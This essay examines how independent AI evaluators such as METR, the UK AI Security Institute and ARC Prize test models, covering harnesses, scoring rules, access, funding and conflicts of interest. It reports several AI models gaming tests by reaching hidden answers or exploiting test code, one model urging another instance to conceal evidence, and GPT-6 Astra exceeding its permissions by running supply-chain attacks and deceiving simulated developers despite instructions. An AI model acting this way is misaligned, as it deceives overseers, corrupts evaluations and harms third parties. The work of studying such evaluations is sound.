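METR used to run its tests on Vivaria, software it had built in 2023. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR checked whether the switch changed the results. On the old tasks, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Two of the five models scored significantly better under Vivaria, apparently because its harness drew slightly stronger performance out of them. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizons under both systems.

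Inspect, which METR adopted in place of its own tool, Vivaria, comes from a government institute rather than a developer, and other evaluators can more easily repeat a test that runs on it. The switch might still look like a step back in technical independence, because IEEE counts the use of one's own tools towards it. METR has since built Hawk, an open-source platform for running large numbers of tests, on top of Inspect.

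Revising the tasks made more difference than the new software. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR says that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and that the new ones probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. An evaluator can therefore shift a widely quoted trend unintentionally, even without pressure from a developer.

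### Who decides what counts as cheating

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that it had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some tasks, the environment did not keep hidden tests or expected answers out of the model's reach. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

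- with cheating as failure, which is METR's standard rule: about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours)
- without the cheating runs: 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours)
- with cheating as success: more than 270 hours

To see how the scoring rule can matter this much, suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its success rate is 1 in 6 (17%) if cheating counts as failure, 1 in 3 (33%) if the cheating runs are discarded and 4 in 6 (67%) if cheating counts as success. If other tasks of that length gave similar results, the 50% horizon would be below 20 hours under METR's standard rule and above 20 hours if cheating counted as success. If the agent cheated in all six runs, discarding them would leave no data for that task. This happened with several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about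 GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's standard rule suits someone who wants to know how much honest work a model will do. It can understate what the model can do, since a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task without it. Understating ability is the more worrying error in a test for dangerous abilities. A developer that controlled the scorer could give a regulator the 11-hour figure and its customers the 270-hour figure, both from the same runs.

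METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. Without a reliable measurement of its own, METR had to base this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company whose model it was assessing.

GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, had caused a similar problem. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news item labelled as AI-generated, gives the model's horizon as 13 hours if runs that exploited the test code count as successes, and 5.7 hours under METR's standard rules. The lower figure depends on METR's reviewers finding the cheating so that they can mark those runs as failures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions further cases of cheating in long tasks that the agent had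 apparently completed.

### Tasks that are too short for the newest models

A horizon of 270 hours is far beyond what the suite could measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, and since May 2026 METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to 50%, so that point is extrapolated from the fitted curve. The human times are also least reliable at the task lengths where the strongest models' horizons now fall. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

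METR (2026) had already called the suite nearly saturated in a progress report that February. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer tests of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but the older suite could not have reliably measured a horizon of about 40 hours.

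The update also includes open-ended tasks that a program cannot easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful. Such tasks come closer to the judgement that real research requires, but METR's staff have to score them. Outsiders can rerun a scoring program, but it is much harder for them to check whether METR's researchers graded too strictly.

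### What the developers still control

METR can choose its tasks, harness and scorer, but it needs a developer's permission to test a closed model before release. In October 2026, METR's *Featured Research* listed 22 assessments and marked 19 as partnerships. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download and run.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw record of the model's intermediate reasoning. It also provided a guide to setting up its Codex harness and answered a questionnaire about risk. This is more than outside testers get by default. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's default as access to models that it intends to release or considers ready for use. OpenAI provides deeper access, such as models that answer even harmful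 requests, when it considers this necessary for the evaluation. Where needed, it also agrees not to store testers' data. Evaluators with private tasks depend on this agreement because they have to send the tasks to OpenAI's servers, and the tasks stay held-out only if the company does not keep them.

OpenAI also told METR about the model's misbehaviour inside the company, including attempts to get another instance to conceal evidence. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI catches and reports fairly open misconduct, it would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR added that a much cleaner record in a future model could be a bad sign, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The reassurance holds only if OpenAI shares what it finds, and METR acknowledged that an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule out hidden misconduct.

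Time is another constraint. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. It states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra and got four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. METR's procedure takes that long even when nothing serious goes wrong, which leaves little time to repair a faulty task and repeat the runs.

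Limited access to the model can slow the work further. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers said they often share one access point with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these difficulties arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

OpenAI's contract terms are strictest on publication. Under the excerpts it released in 2025, testers may use their results for non-commercial research but must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Until a model is released, its outputs and anything the tester creates with it count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

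METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. METR had disclosed the same condition in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover only confidential material and intellectual property, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR could publish anything based only on information that had become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In IEEE's terms, METR had managerial independence over its methods but not over its report.

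Selective publication could distort the record even if OpenAI never edited the text. METR's policy of publishing every time horizon it can stand behind once the model is public offers some protection, but METR does not promise to test every model. In May 2026 its published list had no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity.

METR obtained better terms for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' reasoning. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active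 investigation. METR can repeat such a report at regular intervals instead of having to fit the work into the days before a launch.

Even a review that removes only secrets can weaken a report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as trade secrets can also matter for judging risk. OpenAI replied that it does not seek approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions, which would at least let readers know that evidence is missing.

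### Money, staff and ties to the industry

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, and says that some decline. CNBC (2026) reports that METR was also not paid for investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

Donors fund METR, and its income has grown quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In November 2025 METR (2025) was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work, and in August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million in the previous six months. El Destape names the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among the donors, along with organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded work on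 AI risk.

METR remains small despite this funding. CNBC reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it assesses employ thousands. Those companies still give METR free model access and computing credits. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that this support, along with its work with unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Critics consider METR too close to the AI industry, although METR says it accepts no funding from the leading AI developers. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the established evaluators in general as too closely tied to the top companies. An Anthropic employee has left to work for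 METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

METR has disclosed other ties. It works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and some people involved in one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It recently introduced a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

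The writer Kevin Bass makes a more specific accusation about METR's donors, claiming that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund charities that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz says that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass names, says the shares did not go to it. Even if Bass is right about the money, he would have shown only a possible motive, and would still need evidence that METR treats Anthropic more gently than comparable companies.

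The problem extends to other evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum are closely connected with the industry and with one another through their funders and staff. He cites, for example, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he adds that AEF-1 would miss many of these conflicts because its employment check overlooks recent jobs and pending offers, and because donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess, but this rule alone would not cover the evaluators' donors.

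The usual defence is that few people have the necessary skills. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. This is a reasonable answer for staff, because an assessor without that background might not recognise a cheating model, but it does not explain why donors should be able to keep their stakes private. METR has published findings that are awkward for the companies, such as the possibility of rogue deployments. This suggests that it does not simply protect them, though outsiders cannot know what it would have written with other donors.

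Bak-Coleman shares Brundage and colleagues' concern about the prospect of future access, which more donations would not solve. METR can spend its $71 million on staff, longer tasks and computing power, but only a developer can give it access to an unreleased model. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access to its systems, so METR would now lose more if Anthropic stopped cooperating.

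## The UK AI Security Institute: a government body with its own cyber ranges

Like METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on AI companies for access to their models, but it is part of the British government and does not need donors. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it has been building up its testing team since November 2023. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and build their own simulated networks to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks.

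### How a cyber range works

AISI's simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges. The evaluators hide a piece of text, called the flag, on a target computer, and the model has to find it. A program can score the result by checking whether the model produced the flag. But each challenge tests only a few skills in isolation, while an attack on a real company takes dozens of steps across many machines.

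A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing whether an agent can carry out every step of an attack in sequence. UK AISI describes its ranges as networks of machines, services and weaknesses that experts arrange into a chain. The chain starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, so these ranges do not test whether an agent could get in from outside.

The best-known range is The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from a first survey of the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent may use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so an attempt can fail because the agent gets stuck or because it runs out of tokens.

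AISI reports the share of attempts that complete all 32 steps and the average number of steps completed. An agent that stops at step 30 counts as a failure in the first figure but scores 30 out of 32 in the second. Because the steps must be completed in order, neither figure shows whether an agent that cannot get past step 10 could have done the later ones.

Cooling Tower, another AISI range, simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, failed to complete the range. But the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

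### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, so the seven unfinished ones must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps overall.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

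It is tempting to say that the later checkpoint is twice as good as GPT-5.5, but ten attempts are too few for that. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 finishes in 10, the lower end is the success rate at which an agent would get three or more finishes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The exact calculation gives:

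- 3 of 10: about 7% to 65%
- 6 of 10: about 26% to 88%

Any success rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both results. Intervals can overlap even when two results clearly differ, so a direct comparison is useful. If the models were equally good and nine of their twenty combined attempts succeeded, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. An evaluator would need about 42 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

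The later checkpoint is probably better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that newer benchmarks put the checkpoint well ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits (programs that use a security flaw). AISI's ten attempts could not have settled the question, however independent AISI is.

### The effect of a larger budget

The token budget also affects the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would therefore have reported no finishes. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the cap of 100 million tokens, so that cap is not a natural limit either.

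AISI and Irregular, a security testing company, studied how the token budget affects success on AISI's narrower cyber tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added 5 points (an invented figure), going from 10 to 100 million tokens, or about 3.3 doublings, would raise the success rate by about 17 points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI acknowledged that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

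These effects also appear in time horizons, which AISI calculates for cyber tasks much as METR does for software. AISI normally caps these tests at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. When it raised the cap to 50 million, the 80% horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because an agent can test its own code but can't check medical advice in the same way.

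A developer could therefore make its model look harmless by setting a small budget, even with a valid range and an accurate scorer. AISI addresses this by testing at several budgets and reporting how the score changes. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower bound on the model's capability.

### From undefended networks to Zero Energy

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. In a real company, an intruder who tried one thing after another for hours might be locked out early. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but adds that such tests are much more complex and expensive.

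AISI partly addressed this with a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The range has automatic protection on its machines and much stricter access controls than The Last Ones.

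The builders of The Last Ones planted a route through the network, so they know that an agent can complete it. Zero Energy has no planted route, which is more realistic but makes failures harder to interpret, because a score of zero could mean that the agent was too weak or that there was no way through. There are also no planned steps to count, so the scorer checks whether the agent gained control of the research part of the network.

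Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models did solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate, so a dozen runs can be enough when the result is this one-sided.

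Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra runs had a median cost of $168 and a median duration of 15.4 hours. At that price, 42 attempts would cost about $7,000, so money probably limits sample size less than the short time evaluators get before a release.

The result is still weak evidence about well-defended companies. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outer ones, giving them a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI disclosed this error itself. An evaluator that builds the whole environment also has to find its faults, which outside reviewers can miss.

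In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly says that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

On a cyber range, evaluators tell the model to attack, but they can also test whether it attacks things it has no permission to touch. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI found cheating in every model it had put through its cyber evaluations. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to achieve the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

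In September 2026 AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra for out-of-scope attacks, run in a full simulation that included simulated internet targets. The attacks could not hurt anyone, whereas agents in an AISI test that July had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which harms its victims by tampering with software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also used fake identities to deceive the simulated software developers.

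Part of this may be due to how AISI set up the test. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. A human employee might also take that as a yes, but Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval even after noting in its reasoning that it was probably automated. Vague instructions could explain this first result. However, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI tightened the instructions to confine it to a list of local systems, which is harder to excuse.

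AISI considers simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, the main limitation. Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test, or worse because it thought nothing real was at stake. The 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what it would do in a real network with the same instructions.

AISI also ran the test without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, programs meant to block this kind of activity. This kept the classifiers from masking Astra's own behaviour, but it means the result does not measure the risk from the product OpenAI's customers use.

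An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test a model without its cyber-classifiers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI as saying that it "deliberately disables developer-implemented cyber-classifiers", so AISI apparently switches them off itself, but to do so it needs access that ordinary customers do not have. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 that AISI tested in July were not commercially available. Astra had not been released when AISI tested it. OpenAI could have prevented the September test by refusing access, even though it had no part in designing the simulation.

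### Why a government might build the tests

Cyber ranges are expensive, and AI companies already employ many of the people who could build them, so it is not obvious that a government should build them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways of dividing the work.

| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
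|---|---|---|
| A government institute alone | Independence, information security, access to classified material | Expensive, and does little to help other evaluators develop |
| A government institute with contracted experts | Specialised skills, easier oversight, access to classified material | Expensive, and needs coordination |
| An outside organisation with a grant | Freedom to experiment, and more replication | Less quality control and public accountability |
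| The AI company | Expertise at a lower cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

Thurnherr and colleagues argue that governments should do more of the evaluation work when preventing a particular harm is very important and both the companies and the outside evaluators have competing incentives, such as the hope of repeat business. When a harm could come soon and no good test exists, they would let whoever is fastest build one.

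The case for government evaluation applies fairly well to cyberattacks. In its early lessons, AISI explains that working out how an AI system could lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about the people who might misuse it. State evaluators can use such information. Zero Energy belongs in the second row of the table because AISI brought in a private company for its skills and had the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, look at the design.

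However, outsiders cannot tell how much secret knowledge went into a range or whether it made the range more realistic. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against overestimating the need for security clearances. Much of the work on biological risks, for instance, can use harmless questions about laboratory methods. AISI partly makes up for the secrecy by publishing its tools, including Inspect, the testing software that METR adopted.

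### Government priorities and voluntary access

AISI is publicly funded, so it doesn't need to please customers or donors. In IEEE's terms, it is financially independent of the developers, but like NASA's checkers it depends on a government with its own aims. The technology department (DSIT) announced AISI's first trends report in a December 2025 release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In it, the department said that it wanted AI to deliver growth, new jobs and better public services, and that AISI's report was not intended to make policy recommendations.

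Ministers also use the results. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* says that the Prime Minister received the Zero Energy findings before he made a statement on keeping AI under human control, and that AISI published them the day after the statement. This is proper, since AISI exists to inform ministers. But a government would welcome reassuring results if it wanted to attract AI investment, or alarming ones if it were about to propose restrictions. Nothing in these cases suggests that AISI changed a finding to suit either aim. These preferences are more likely to influence which risks it studies and when it publishes, which outsiders would find much harder to detect.

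AISI's public funding does not give it a right to test companies' models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart as voluntary. A company that disliked AISI's findings could give it less time with the next model, or only the version with safeguards on. AISI has some bargaining power because it can offer more in return than METR can, such as expertise in national security and direct contact with ministers, and because a company may not want to be seen refusing a government.

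The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in much the same position. It has tested OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and in July 2025 it tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new flaws that an attacker could have combined with another weakness to take over the agent's session in about 50% of attempts. OpenAI describes this as joint work to find and fix faults. Such work is useful to customers, but it is closer to lending a developer extra specialists than to independently assessing its product for the public.

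Like METR, both institutes can test open-weight models, which anyone can download, without a company's permission. AISI's list of publications shows that it assessed one such model, Kimi K3, with CAISI in 2026. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. Both institutes depend on the developers for access to those closed models.

### Why AISI does not certify models as safe

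AISI has its own staff, money and simulations, but in October 2024 it wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification that a model is safe. It considered them useful for checking companies' claims, helping developers improve their safeguards and preparing the government for new risks.

The results from its ranges since then support this caution. In April 2026 Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower. By May, a later checkpoint of the same model had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, so a certificate based on the April result would have been out of date within weeks. A safety certificate would also have to rest mainly on failed attacks. A successful attack is firm evidence that a model can carry it out under the test conditions, but a failure may come from a small budget, a weak harness or an obstacle early in the chain.

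Certification would also require evaluators to agree on how to test. AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

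Under the guidance, evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start, and use conditions that resemble real use as far as practical. When comparing models, they should always score answers in the same way, but they need not always use identical prompts and settings. A prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is, which matters if the aim is to find the most each model can do. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should record every change and its effect, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

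The guidance settles little about how to build a cyber range. It covers existing tests that a program or another model can grade, mostly sets of questions. It leaves out how to build new tests, how to interpret the results and the special problems of testing agents, although it states that many of its practices also apply to agents. It also leaves open whether tests that use less computing power count as good practice, which matters for a range that no model could finish on fewer than 30 million tokens. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance and still build ranges with different defences, budgets and definitions of success. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to turn to agents next.

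## ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath: who owns the tasks and the harness

The guidance from the network of government institutes lets evaluators adjust prompts and settings to the model they are testing, as long as they record every change. Such settings can greatly affect scores. In a September 2026 result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another.

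The games make up ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. The foundation owns the games and runs the tests, but the models run on their developers' servers. In the run that scored 99.9%, OpenAI's software also managed Astra's memory.

### How an agent plays and how the foundation scores it

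In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the agent presses a key, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees the next screen. The prompt tells it to win but not how, so it has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the agent has learned.

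The foundation tries out each game on ten members of the public and keeps it only if at least two of them complete every level on their first encounter. Their play also sets the human baseline. For a given level, let *h* be the baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and *a* the number the agent takes:

- score for a completed level = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15
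- score for an unfinished level = 0
- score for the game = weighted average of the level scores, with weight 1 for level 1, weight 2 for level 2 and so on

Suppose a game has five levels that each take a person 10 actions. An agent completes the first two in 10 actions each, the third in 20 and the fourth in 40, and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0. The weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0 = 4, and the weights add up to 15. The agent therefore scores 4 ÷ 15, or about 27%, although it completed four of the five levels.

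The maximum of 1.15 limits the reward for exploiting a fault in a game. Without it, an agent that finished a 20-action level in two actions would score 100 for that level instead of about 1. A further cap limits the score for a whole game to 100%.

The score measures efficiency, not the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

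### Hiding the games from the company that runs the model

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and reserves the last 55, the fully private set, for its prize competition. Outside researchers can use only the public games, as *Schema* (2026), a paper on game-playing agents, did. The foundation keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard, and it has released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves.

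To test a closed model on the semi-private games, ARC Prize has to send every screen to the developer's servers, and it has no technical way to stop the developer from keeping a copy. It therefore requires the developer to agree not to store any data, leaves web search off so that the model cannot leak the games, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It calls the set semi-private because it acknowledges that some games may still leak.

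These agreements can also keep a model off the leaderboard. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on the condition that it could retain all prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its private tests under that condition. When Astra came out in September, Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published result, which left the public without an independent score for one of the strongest models.

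The Batch also reports that evaluators could not always tell which model they were testing. Anthropic's safety classifiers diverted some prompts from Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's coding agent recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who missed those entries would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

A developer could train a model on thousands of similar puzzles even if the benchmark's private tasks stayed perfectly secret. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt neither explained the code nor named the benchmark. The foundation therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different in kind from the public ones.

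ARC Prize also checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. This works only if it knows how much harder one set is than the other, but it calls the public games easier in its 2026 paper and harder in its current testing policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the paper. An unexpectedly high semi-private score could mean that games had leaked, or just that the semi-private set was easier than ARC Prize thought.

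### The dispute over what a model may remember

At first the foundation wanted to test models with as little software around them as possible. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried these harnesses on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that scores obtained with such harnesses mainly measure the human ingenuity that went into them.

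OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects to a different effect of the minimal set-up: the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, this limit allows at most 42 screens, while some levels take a person about 50 actions.

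OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between turns, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. This comparison is doubtful because Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games with the official harness. The article also reports Chollet's reply, in which he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

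### What Astra's two scores support

In September the foundation tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management, which in this case meant OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here:

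| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at its lowest effort setting than with the Standard harness at its highest, and it cost less. The two headline figures are each the best of six runs, at different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

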